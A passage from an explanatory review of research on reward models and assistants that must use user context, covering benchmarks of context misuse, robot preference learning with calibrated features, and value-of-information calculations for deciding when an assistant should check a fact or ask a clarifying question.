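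Tied scores and random tie-breaking would also produce GPT-4 Turbo's seemingly ideal nonsense score of 49.3 percent. The larger Llama model chose the worse answer most of the time, which suggests that it followed the part of the instruction about nonsensical answers but not the part about random ratings.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues ran a similar test with medical questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). When they reversed the criterion and left the answer unchanged, a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 16.8 percent of cases for one model's answers and 32.2 percent for another's. Other tests, including those in *EVALUESTEER* (2025), *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) and *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), have also found weaknesses.

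### Recovering a profile from a few choices

Users rarely describe their context with every request, so Pitis and colleagues also tested whether a system could infer a lasting description of the user from earlier choices. They gave GPT-4 Turbo sets of 20 comparisons with randomly chosen winners and asked it to describe a person who would choose that way. They kept five profiles that led to different choices often enough, then had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the RPR test answers as each person.

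Next, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new profile of a person based on 2 to 32 of their choices on other requests. CARM used this profile to predict the person's choices on the test.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| Original profile | 80.3% |

Two choices provided 40 percent of the benefit of the original profile, and 32 choices provided 85 percent. With 32 choices, accuracy rose from 31.3 to 76.4 percent for one person whose tastes contradicted the model's usual assumptions, but only from 53.0 to 60.5 percent for another.

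Poddar and colleagues' encoder summarized earlier choices as a list of numbers. The advantage of a written profile is that users can read and correct it. But GPT-4 Turbo invented the people, made their choices and inferred their profiles from those choices. Real people are less consistent than a character who follows a written description, so inferring their profiles might take many more choices.

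Even an accurate profile would not show which essay is due, since one student could take the nutrition class and enter the business competition in the same month.

### Limits of the synthetic data

Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their data are mostly in English, contain only single exchanges and do not come from real human feedback. GPT-4 Turbo generated the two criteria for each request as points on which people might reasonably disagree. People whose preferences rest on a reason it did not generate are missing from the data, which is the same problem that hidden context poses.

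The researchers also made the comparisons easy on purpose, because they preferred clear labels to difficult cases. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each answer to fit its criterion. The business criterion for the pineapple essay mentions "economic impact," and the business draft uses the word "economic" twice. A model could often find the right answer by matching words, without understanding what a competition judge would look for. Scenarios reduce this problem because they are not supposed to state the criterion, but the business scenario also contains "economic benefits."

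GPT-4 Turbo's review also missed some flaws. The request was for five paragraphs, but each draft is a single paragraph outlining what the essay will cover, so a real student might reject both.

In RPR, the context always decides the comparison. Real contexts also include many facts that should make no difference, such as the student's favorite color, and high accuracy on RPR does not show that a model can ignore them. CARM may have learned some of this ability from the generic contexts in its training, but those contexts contain no irrelevant details that could mislead it.

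Other researchers have reused the data, including in *MiCRo* (2025), but the dataset's coverage is also thin. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), only five categories of criteria had enough test examples for a reliable evaluation.

Human judgments are available for some narrower questions. *RLBFF* (2025) introduced PrincipleBench, which has 487 samples and keeps a label only if three people agreed on it. Its principles concern faults that people usually dislike in any context, such as repetition or missing information. PrincipleBench therefore tests whether a model can apply a stated standard, but it provides little evidence about preferences that reverse with context.

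### When context changes how much a feature matters

CARM has to learn from examples how any piece of text might affect any preference. A robot in a kitchen can start from a stronger assumption, that context changes how much a feature matters while the person's underlying preference stays the same. When a stove heats up, for example, people want the robot to stay farther away, but they cared about safety all along. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) built a method on this assumption in *Context Matters*, later retitled *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*.

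The method starts with features that people can name, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the stove. For each feature, a small neural network takes its value, along with the robot's full description of the scene, and produces a calibrated feature between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of these calibrated features. The weights represent the person's general priorities, such as how much safety matters compared with speed, and do not change with the context.

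In the simulations, one rule for the stove used a distance d and a heat h, both scaled from 0 to 1. With the stove off, the calibrated feature was 1 at every distance. With the stove on, it was

(d + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3,

cut off at 0 and 1. At full heat, this gives 0 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.61 at a distance of 0.9. Moving away from the stove therefore improves the reward when it is hot and makes no difference when it is off, although the weight is the same.

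To learn the calibrated features, the robot shows a person two scenes and asks in which one it better respects a single feature. For example, one scene might show a full coffee mug close to a laptop and the other an empty mug, and the person might say that the robot better respects the laptop's safety in the second. The person can also answer that the scenes are equal, as when the stove is off in both. The robot trains the networks on these answers using the Bradley–Terry model. It then asks which scene the person prefers overall, and uses those answers to set the weights.

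The robot's description of the scene already includes the heat of the stove. The robot learns how the person's preferences depend on that heat from questions that isolate the effect of one feature at a time. An ordinary comparison mixes the effect of heat with everything else the person cares about.

### Data savings and a study with 12 people

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. They compared it with networks that learned a shared representation from up to 50 training tasks. The method and the networks first received the same number of questions, 100 when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected three. Both then had to learn new priorities from a few ordinary comparisons.

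After five comparisons, the method predicted preferences more accurately than the best alternative in all 12 settings, by 3.9 to 14.9 percentage points. In the setting with the largest gain, its accuracy was 80.2 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for the alternative. The paper reports that the method needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons to reach the same accuracy. This excludes the first 100 to 300 questions, so the method reduces the total number of questions most when a robot can reuse the calibrated features for many tasks.

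The tests also favored the method in some ways. The simulated people followed the structure the method assumes, with fixed weights on calibrated features. When context affected only one feature, the researchers specified which one, and all 100 questions were about that feature. When context affected all three features, the method's advantage after five comparisons was smaller, between 3.9 and 9.3 points.

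The method sometimes failed to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. The simulated heat could take any value from 0 to 1, so random scenes almost never had the stove completely off. This is the problem of rare exceptions again. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest choosing the questions more actively, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) develops that approach by focusing comparisons on features that the robot's existing instructions leave unclear. But if the robot wrongly flags a feature as unclear, it sets aside what it had already learned and starts from a worse position.

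In the study with real people, 12 participants taught the robot how the heat of a stove and the sharpness of a utensil should affect the distance it keeps. They answered 100 questions about each feature, which the researchers expected to take 8 to 10 minutes. Participants then explored four unlabeled versions of what the robot had learned, one based on none of their answers and the others on the first 25, 50 and 100. They rated each version from 4 to 28 for how well it matched their preferences.

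| Answers used | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 22.3 |
| 100 | 22.7 |

So 50 answers were nearly as good as 100. The ratings show that people can answer such questions and recognize their own preferences in the result. But participants saw a display of which positions the robot would favor rather than a robot doing a task. The study also did not test the method against ordinary comparisons, so the evidence for data savings comes only from simulated people.

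### Where the assumption fails

The participants disagreed about how context should affect the robot's behavior. Seven of the 12 gave the same general rule for the stove, that the robot should stay farther away as the heat rises, and the other five each had their own version. One wanted the robot's hand to stay outside a circle around the stove, however hot it was. The method can learn this rule, but a designer who assumed that distance from a cold stove never matters would have misjudged this person's preference.

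Another participant wanted the robot farther from a hotter stove "except when there's a spatula in hand." A robot holding a spatula is presumably cooking, so it needs to be near the hot stove. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues assume that heat has the same effect in every task, which is why the robot can reuse a calibrated feature in new tasks, but here the effect depends on the task. The network could learn the exception if its description of the scene includes the spatula, but a cautious rule learned from other tasks would keep the robot away from the pan.

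The pineapple essay fits the assumption if the features are how well an essay covers nutrition and how well it covers business. Nutrition matters more for the nutrition class, and business matters more for the competition. Which draft is better therefore depends on where the essay will be submitted, even though more coverage of either subject never counts against it.

The milk carton is a harder case. Freshness matters to both the shopper with a toddler and the one making pancakes, but in opposite directions. If the system asked which carton better respects freshness, both would point to the fresh one, and the system couldn't tell from their answers that one of them wanted the other carton.

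## How often reward models misuse the context they receive

A reward model can rank the two pineapple pizza drafts wrongly in three ways. The assignment may be missing from its input. The assignment may be there but have no effect on the scores. Or the model may use the assignment for the wrong reason. For example, it might favor the business draft because "economic" appears in both the draft and the assignment, even if the assignment said to avoid economic arguments.

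If deleting the context doesn't change a reward model's scores, the model isn't using it. Reversing the context's meaning should switch the scores, so if they don't switch, the model is scoring for a wrong reason. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these failures. Six works from 2025 and 2026 measured them or tried to repair them.

### One relevant fact among two hundred

The benchmark *EVALUESTEER* tests whether a model can find the part of a user's profile that matters. The researchers took 18 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll on moral and political attitudes, and turned each person's answers into about 200 statements, such as "God is not important in my life." They paired each person's statements with 16 sets of style preferences, covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. GPT-4o answered 24 questions from opposing standpoints and in different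 styles. In 165,888 comparisons, the model being tested had to pick the answer the user would prefer.

The researchers tested four language models as judges and two trained reward models. With the full profile, the best accuracy was about 75 percent, up from 42 percent with no profile, where guessing would give 50. The profile contained the needed facts, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just the relevant preferences. The six models tested included GPT-4.1 Mini but not the larger GPT-4.1, so part of the 25-point shortfall from perfect accuracy may be due to weaker models rather than the irrelevant statements in the profile.

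Some errors clearly came from unused context. GPT-4.1 Mini at first chose a religious answer for a user whose profile contained the statement about God. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, it found the statement and chose the secular answer. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the context included values, and Qwen-2.5-7B's by 2 to 4, but did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.1 8B.

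Other errors are harder to classify. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, the models favored style by an average of 33 percentage points. They still favored style when the profile contained four statements of each kind, so the amount of text about each was not the reason. But unless the prompt set a priority, the profile didn't show which mattered more to the user. The benchmark counts the answer that matches the user's values as correct, although some people would prefer a short answer they disagree with to a long one they agree with.

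### A purpose stated in the request

The relevant fact can be hard to find in a profile, but *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) states it openly in the request. One of its tasks is to define armed robbery. A user preparing legal documents needs a terse, formal definition, while a user running a safety workshop for teenagers needs a long, casual explanation with examples.

The benchmark has 1,097 tasks, each with four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a request that the answer suits best and two paraphrases of that request. Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of reward models and judges. They measured how often a model scored the intended answer above one alternative and above all three, and how often it ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings of a request.

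| Model | Above one alternative | Above all three | Same ranking for all wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking four answers | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ranking four answers | 58.2% | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The first two models were about equally accurate, but the much larger Qwen model was far less stable. A paraphrase leaves the user's purpose unchanged, so a ranking that changes with the wording depends partly on something irrelevant. The measure is strict, though, because a model counts as inconsistent even if only the two worst answers trade places and the user would still get the same answer.

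Results also depend on how ties are scored. Qwen2.5-7B preferred the intended answer only 43.8 percent of the time when it graded each answer separately from 1 to 10. This is worse than guessing, but Zhou and Li's formula counts ties as misses, and whole-number grades often tie. Pitis and colleagues broke GPT-4 Turbo's ties at random, a method that would have given Qwen2.5-7B a higher score.

Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and the researchers inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand. It would help to know how often human readers pick the intended answer, because a score of 70 percent would be poor if they managed 95 percent but close to the best possible if they managed 75.

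### Documents that do not contain the answer

Using context correctly sometimes means noticing that it is insufficient. A legal assistant might receive ten passages of criminal law, none of which covers the user's question. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models then prefer a response that declines to answer.

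They first used ContextualJudgeBench, an existing set of comparisons on general topics. When the documents were insufficient, the 15 ordinary language models they tested preferred the response that abstained in only 20 to 36 percent of pairs. Skywork-Reward-8B, a specialized reward model, did so in 2 percent, and SFR-Judge-8B, another specialized model, in 50 percent. These percentages are based on about 50 pairs.

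The table also averages the rates for answerable and unanswerable questions, as the TicToc score did for looking things up, so a model that ignores the context gets 50 percent.

| Model | Prefers an answer when the documents support one | Prefers an abstention when they do not | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-8B | 74.4% | 30.0% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 93.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 56.8% | 50.0% | 53.4% |
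| Skywork-Reward-8B | 70.0% | 2.0% | 36.0% |
| Ministral-8B after training | 93.0% | 78.0% | 85.5% |

Ministral-8B preferred answers at nearly the same rate whether or not the documents supported them. SFR-Judge-8B had a better figure, 50 percent against Ministral's 30, but it also accepted supported answers less often.

Response length could explain part of this. For ordinary language models, the researchers scored a response by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each word. Every extra word lowers the total, so the method favors short responses. Franzone and colleagues connect the weak results on abstention to this bias, but it cannot explain Skywork's result, because that model outputs a score directly.

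The researchers then built 1,220 legal comparisons from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. In the original pairs, abstentions averaged about 11 or 12 tokens (words or parts of words), while the competing answers averaged about 100. Training Ministral-8B on these pairs raised its accuracy on the legal test only from 59.3 to 61.9 percent. When the researchers rewrote responses to make the lengths similar, accuracy rose to 81.8 percent, and adding the general comparisons raised it to 84.9 percent. The test also contained rewritten refusals, so the model may have learned to recognize their style. But its improvement on ContextualJudgeBench, from 30 to 78 percent on unanswerable questions, suggests that it also learned something about missing evidence.

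A model can score above chance while barely using its context, as happened in a test on US housing law. Each yes-or-no question came with the relevant statute. Before training, Ministral-8B answered 54.2 percent correctly, slightly above chance. But it chose "yes" almost every time regardless of the statute, so it got all the "yes" questions right and almost none of the "no" questions. After training, it was right on 60.7 percent of the "yes" questions and 74.2 percent of the "no" questions.

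### A user's past choices with the labels reversed

When a user has written no profile, a system can put their past comparisons into the prompt and mark the answer they chose in each. *Using Context Is Not Enough* tested whether reward models use those marks. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B, to predict which of two new answers a simulated user would choose, given four of that user's earlier choices.

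They then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the earlier comparisons without changing the text. They kept a swap only if every simulated user who fit the altered history would make the opposite choice on the new pair. A model that used the history correctly should therefore reverse its prediction. Only 14.05 percent of the originally correct predictions changed. The rate for Qwen was 6.83 percent with two kinds of user and 20.82 percent with four.

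The examples had a large effect during training, but what the models learned from them was of little use on new questions. With two kinds of user, including the examples in the prompt raised Qwen's accuracy on its training data from 48.4 to 97.1 percent, and Llama's from 49.6 to 99.8 percent. On new questions, Qwen got only 53.3 percent right and Llama 51.9 percent.

The paper suggests that the reward models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had been asked before. The experiment's design makes this plausible. The researchers drew each set of four past comparisons from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations, but the training data had only 7,516 examples. A combination could therefore identify a training example almost uniquely. A model could memorize that the first answer wins when those four questions appear, without learning what the user likes, and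 this would not help it with new questions.

Telling Qwen to pay attention to the labels did not solve the problem. The share of predictions that changed rose slightly with two kinds of user, from 6.83 to 8.98 percent, but fell with four, from 20.82 to 8.17 percent. Accuracy with four kinds also fell. This resembles the nonsense-instruction tests, in which some models' judgments barely changed when they were explicitly told to judge differently.

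### Writing the choices into the weights

The repair that *Using Context Is Not Enough* proposes changes some of the model's weights for each user. The network represents the chosen answer as a list of numbers k⁺ and the rejected answer as k⁻. For each past comparison, the method updates a matrix of weights W by

W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where v is a direction associated with a high reward and η sets the size of the step. In the simplified version that the researchers analyze, a new answer then gains reward to the extent that it resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one. The labels determine the sign of the update, so the model cannot use the examples without them.

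The researchers prove that reversing every label in the history reverses the change the history makes to the score gap between two new answers, but the prediction may stay the same. Suppose the model scores one answer 0.5 higher than the other before it sees any history, and the history with its true labels adds 1 to that lead. The lead becomes 1.5 with the true labels and −0.5 with the reversed ones, so the prediction changes. If the initial lead is 1.5, it becomes 2.5 with the true labels and 0.5 with the reversed ones, so the model picks the same answer both times.

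In the label test, the method changed 77.81 percent of initially correct predictions. The table gives Qwen's accuracy on new questions. The strongest alternative was usually a method that fine-tunes a small set of weights for each user.

| Simulated users | Examples in the prompt | Best alternative | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two kinds | 53.3% | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| Four kinds | 60.5% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
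| Mixtures of ten reward models | 51.1% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

The largest gain over the best alternative was 5.85 points, and the average gain across both models was 3.94. When there were four kinds of user, the best alternative was the prompt itself. The method responds to labels much better than it predicts choices, which it gets right only 64 percent of the time. All the users were simulated, and each had only four past choices.

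Even a model that uses the labels may misestimate how strong a preference is. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyzed a simplified transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. For each past comparison, their network takes the difference in features between the two answers and makes it positive or negative according to the person's choice. It then averages these signed differences and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix learned from other people.

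Suppose answers always differ by one unit in a single feature, and a person gives that feature a weight θ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average settles at tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 when θ is 1 and 0.96 when θ is 4. No fixed multiplier can recover both weights from these averages. A multiplier of 2.16 gives the correct weight of 1 for the first person, but 2.09 instead of 4 for the second. The network would then predict that the second person picks their preferred answer 89 percent of the time, when the true rate is 98 percent. More examples would not help, because the average has already settled.

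Sun and colleagues prove that this kind of network can remain wrong about some people even with unlimited comparisons. They extend the claim to "expressive transformer architectures" in their introduction, but the theorem covers only the single-layer network. In the simple case above, fitting the Bradley–Terry model directly would recover both weights, so the comparisons contain enough information.

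They address this by giving the network another input, the person's response time, which Xing's tilted-bar data also linked to the size of a difference. They prove that this removes the lasting error in their setting and report better adaptation on simulated data and real human decisions. A chatbot user's response time would be a less reliable signal because it also depends on answer length and interruptions.

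### A value and the feature that came with it

Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to practice family medicine. An assistant could record every choice correctly and still recommend family doctors who don't explain the options. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test that separates a value from a surface feature that accompanied it.

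In the test's examples, a user always chooses an option with one value and one feature over an option with a different value and feature. In one case, the user prefers a legal tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects past errors and always works the same way. The test question swaps the features, so the tool that avoids harming people now always works the same way, and the tool that corrects past errors adapts to its user. The model has to predict which one the user will choose.

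Nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value in only 30 percent of 104,725 trials, with individual models ranging from 23 to 40 percent. More examples did not help. The rate was 31 percent with the fewest examples and 30 percent with 20 or 40. It varied more with the value itself, as models followed tradition 51 percent of the time but most other values much less often.

Not all of the other 70 percent are errors. In the examples, the value and the feature always occur together, so the user's choices fit both explanations equally well, as in the summer camp's records, where the cannonballs were both wet and loud. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-based choice is not always reasonable. The result shows which explanation the models tend to choose when the examples don't favor either one.

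When an additional experiment removed this ambiguity by telling the models to follow the deeper value, the rate rose only to 33 percent. Without that instruction, step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate to 25 percent, apparently because the models' reasoning often mentioned the surface features. The models did well when told which values the options expressed, so they may have had more trouble inferring the value than applying it.

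People could identify the values in the options. When participants were told which value a user preferred, they predicted the matching choice in 91 percent of 200 trials. But the models had to infer the value from examples, so 91 percent is not a human score on the same task.

Updating weights from past choices would also fail to show whether the user chose an answer for the value or the feature. The chosen and rejected answers differ in both, so the update strengthens both. To distinguish them, a system needs a choice in which the two conflict, or a statement of the user's reason.

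### Why the rates do not combine

The table restates five of the results as failure rates. It leaves out Sun and colleagues, whose main result is a theorem. A model that guessed would fail half the time in every row.

| Work | What the model has to use | How it receives it | What counts as a miss | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *EVALUESTEER* | The user's values and style | A profile with about 200 statements of value | Choosing the other answer | About 25%, best model |
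| Zhou and Li | The user's purpose | A description in the request | Not scoring the intended answer higher | 30%, best model |
| Franzone and colleagues | The lack of evidence | Retrieved documents | Preferring an answer to an abstention | 64–80%, ordinary models |
| *Using Context Is Not Enough* | Which answers the user chose | Four labeled comparisons | Keeping a correct prediction after the labels change | 86%, average |
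| Ashkinaze and colleagues | The value behind the choices | 5 to 40 examples | Following the surface feature | 70%, average |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless. Some describe the best model, and others describe a group of models. The 86 percent covers only predictions that were correct before the labels changed, while the 70 percent includes trials in which either choice was defensible. The 25 percent may include both facts the model never found and facts it found but weighed differently from the benchmark.

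These numbers also don't measure error rates in ordinary use, because the researchers selected or built comparisons in which the context decides the answer. If context mattered in one comparison in ten, and a model got 30 percent of those wrong, these errors would affect 3 percent of all comparisons. But real profiles can be incomplete or out of date, which would add errors these tests do not include. Most of the models are also small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

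The choice of fix depends more on the kind of error than on the error rate. If the fact is missing from the context, someone has to supply it. If the fact is present but the model doesn't use it, a shorter profile may help, as may training on pairs of answers whose ranking reverses when the context changes. If the model uses the fact for the wrong reason, more of the same data can strengthen the shortcut it relies on. The remedy is data in which the shortcut fails. If the shortcut is length, for example, the data could include refusals as long as the answers they compete with.

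### Dates, provenance and exceptions

These benchmarks mostly test values, style, purpose and evidence. None of them varies the date while keeping the request and the answers the same. TicToc varies elapsed time, but it tests whether an assistant looks something up again, not whether a reward model prefers the fresher of two answers. A reward model could score well on all five benchmarks and still give a top score to an outdated answer, such as last month's share price.

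Provenance is missing for the more basic reason that the two responses in these comparisons always differ in their text, so the model can look for the difference there. An original painting and its exact copy differ only in their history. A suitable test would have the model choose between two identical texts with different authors, once for a user who cares about authorship and once for a user who does not. Swapping the authors' names should reverse the model's choice for the first user and make no difference for the second. The label experiments with AI judges swapped the names but did not specify a user who cared about authorship.

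These average accuracy scores would barely change if a model missed every rare exception, like the flour that cost one cent too much. The legal comparisons come closest to testing exceptions, because a response counts as complete only if it includes the conditions and exceptions its conclusion needs. But completeness decided 38 of the 1,220 pairs, and only two of those were in the test set.

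## Checking the date or asking the person: the value of information

When an agent lacks a fact, it can look the fact up, ask the person or act without it. Looking and asking both take time, so the agent needs to estimate the value of information, which is how much better its decision would turn out if it learned the fact first.

The milk carton can illustrate the calculation, with invented numbers. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to serve someone a glass of milk. Fresh milk is worth 2 units to the person, drinking spoiled milk is worth −30, and getting no milk is worth 0. If 90 percent of cartons are fresh, serving the milk without checking has an expected utility of

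0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−30) = −1.2,

so an agent that can't check should serve none. If the agent reads the date first, it can serve the fresh milk and leave the spoiled milk, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average. Reading the date therefore raises the expected utility from 0 to 1.8, and the agent should do it if the effort costs less than that.

In the general formula, a stands for an option, such as serving the milk, and y for a possible result of a check or question q:

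VoI(q) = Σ p(y) max E[u(a, z) | y] − max E[u(a, z)].

Each "max" picks the option with the highest expected utility. The first term averages the value of the best option after each possible result, and the second is the value of the best option now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and a 1966 article by Ronald Howard.

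Leaving aside the resources used to get it, the value of information can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. The proof in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and that the question changes only what the agent knows.

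A check is most valuable when the agent is close to changing its decision. The table shows the same calculation for different shares of fresh cartons.

| Chance that the milk is fresh | Best choice without checking | Value of that choice | Value of reading the date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Serve none | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | Serve none | 0 | 1.80 |
| 93.75% | Either | 0 | 1.875 |
| 99% | Serve | 1.68 | 0.30 |
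| 100% | Serve | 2.00 | 0 |

The same calculation shows when an assistant should check a hotel room's availability again. In the earlier example, a room listed as free had a 1.5 percent chance of being taken after three minutes, 52 percent after three hours and 75 percent after three days. Suppose sending a guest to a free room is worth 1 unit, sending them to a taken one is worth −10, and sending them nowhere is worth 0. Checking again is worth 0.15 after three minutes, 0.48 after three hours and 0.25 after three days. The value is lower after three days than after three hours because the room is more likely to be taken, and the assistant would not recommend it without checking in either case.

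### Two missing facts

Now suppose the person is equally likely to want the milk for drinking or for a use where its age doesn't matter and serving it is always worth 2. The agent doesn't know how old the milk is (the fact) or whether the person minds (the dependence). If 90 percent of cartons are fresh, serving without checking or asking is worth 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.4, so the agent's best choice is now to serve.

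| What the agent learns first | Expected utility | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.4 | – |
| The date | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| The use | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The gains from learning each fact alone add up to 2.0, but learning both gains only 1.5, because either fact can prevent the same accident. Serving the milk without knowing either fact causes harm only if the milk is old and the person drinks it. This has a 5 percent chance of happening and a loss of 30, so the average loss is 1.5. An agent that knows only the date avoids this accident but also withholds old milk from people who could have used it, for an average loss of 0.1. An agent that knows only how the person will use the milk avoids the accident by refusing everyone who wants to drink it, for an average loss of 0.9.

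The value of a question therefore depends on what the agent already knows. Asking about the use is worth nothing if the date shows that the milk is fresh, and 1 if it shows that the milk is old. Suppose that reading the date and asking about the use each reduce the gain by 0.5. Doing both every time gives a net gain of 0.5, and reading only the date gives 0.9. The best plan is to read the date first, then ask about the use only if the milk is old, which gives 0.95.

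Two facts can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose there are two cartons of milk, one fresh and one old, and the person is equally likely to want fresh milk for a toddler or sour milk for pancakes. The right carton is worth 2 and the wrong one 0. If the agent learns only which carton is fresh, or only what the milk is for, it still has to guess. Each fact alone is therefore worth nothing, but together they raise the expected value from 1 to 2. An agent that values questions one at a time would ask neither, because it would assign no value to whichever came first.

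### A fact the agent has never considered

An agent that has never considered dates treats every carton as fresh. It expects 2 units from serving the milk, and no result it considers possible would change its decision. Both terms of the formula therefore equal 2, and the agent calculates that the check is worth nothing. In the original example, where the person drinks the milk, serving it is actually worth −1.2 units.

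The economist John Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, separates these two kinds of ignorance. The value of awareness is the gain from considering a possibility before learning whether it is true. An agent that realizes milk can be old no longer serves it unchecked, which raises its expected utility from −1.2 to 0, so the value of awareness is 1.2. Reading the date then adds 1.8, the value of information, for a total gain of 3.

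Under Quiggin's assumptions, this total depends only on how likely each state of the world is and on the best outcome available in it. Suppose the agent can also pour the milk with a warning to smell it first, which is worth 1 if the milk is fresh and 0 if it is old. An agent that is aware that the milk could be old can now expect 0.9 without reading the date. Awareness is then worth 2.1 and reading the date 0.9, but the total is still 3. When a cautious option is available, most of the benefit comes from knowing that something could be wrong.

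*The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis) shows that information can have negative value when an agent's awareness is incomplete, because the agent can misinterpret it even if its beliefs about everything it has considered are correct.

An agent that learned from examples may easily be unaware of a rare problem, since it needs about 3/p examples to be reasonably sure of seeing one that occurs with frequency p. The formula can't reveal such a problem, because it only compares possibilities that someone has already listed. The LessWrong post *value of information four examples* makes a similar point about choosing a career, where listing the options is probably harder than picking one.

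### Weighing each question against its cost

Dong and colleagues turned the formula into a procedure for AI assistants. A language model starts with a list of things the user might want and gives each a probability. For each of several multiple-choice or yes-no questions, it then estimates how likely each answer is. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation and re-estimates the probabilities of what the user wants. The new probabilities give the expected utility of the best action after each answer.

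For each question, the procedure averages the value of acting after each possible answer, then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. If the best question has a positive value, the assistant asks it, updates its probabilities with the answer and starts again. Otherwise it acts. With the milk, it would read the date and then ask what the milk was for only if the milk was old. It would also fail on the toddler and the pancakes, because it looks only one question ahead.

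Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. One game mixed two tasks, identifying one of 100 animals for 1 point and diagnosing one of 15 diseases for 10. They compared the procedure with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model reported a certain level of confidence. Although they tuned these rules separately for each penalty for asking a question, the procedure matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows Gemini's results on the mixed game.

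| Cost per question | Best tuned rule | Reward with that rule | Reward with value of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The best simple rule changed with the penalty for asking, so a developer would have to retune it whenever the penalty changed. But the new procedure did worse than the best simple rule at the two highest penalties. At a penalty of 0.20 it would have done better by never asking, so it must have overestimated the value of its questions. One possible reason is that it picks the question with the highest estimated value, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Gemini and GPT-4.1 also estimated their own accuracy less well on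 diseases than on animals.

Dong and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free, but someone still has to supply the stakes and the penalty for asking a question. In the milk example, the −30 for spoiled milk is itself one of the person's preferences. If each carton had a 90 percent chance of being fresh, an agent that had learned −3 instead would serve every carton without knowing the date, and would value knowing it at only 0.3.

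### Acting first and accepting a correction

A person who gets the wrong essay can say so, but in Dong and colleagues' framework the conversation ends when the assistant acts. REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, also accounts for what the assistant could learn from a correction.

To answer an ambiguous question, REVOIR has a language model propose five interpretations and score how well each fits the conversation. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The model drafts an answer and rates it under each interpretation, and the weighted average of these ratings, minus the cost to the user of reading the answer, is R. If the user can respond with a correction, the value of acting is

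V_act = R + P(R′ − C),

where P is the chance of a correction, R′ is the expected value of the second answer and C is the cost of writing the correction. REVOIR estimates P as 1 minus the largest weight, so an assistant that gives its favorite interpretation a weight of 0.6 expects a correction 40 percent of the time.

To value a question, REVOIR simulates one reply for each interpretation and calculates the expected value of acting after the reply. It then subtracts a penalty for reading the question and writing the reply. It does this for five candidate questions and asks the best one only if its value exceeds V_act.

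Suppose the pineapple pizza essay is for the nutrition class with probability 0.6 and the business competition with probability 0.4. The right essay is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A question and its reply together subtract 0.10, and a correction subtracts 0.15. Asking first is therefore worth 0.9. Writing the nutrition essay immediately is worth 0.6 if the user can't correct the assistant, but 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.94 if they can. Writing immediately is better in the second case because a correction is needed only when the first guess is wrong, whereas asking always subtracts 0.10. This reasoning doesn't apply to the milk, because by the time the person complains they have already drunk it.

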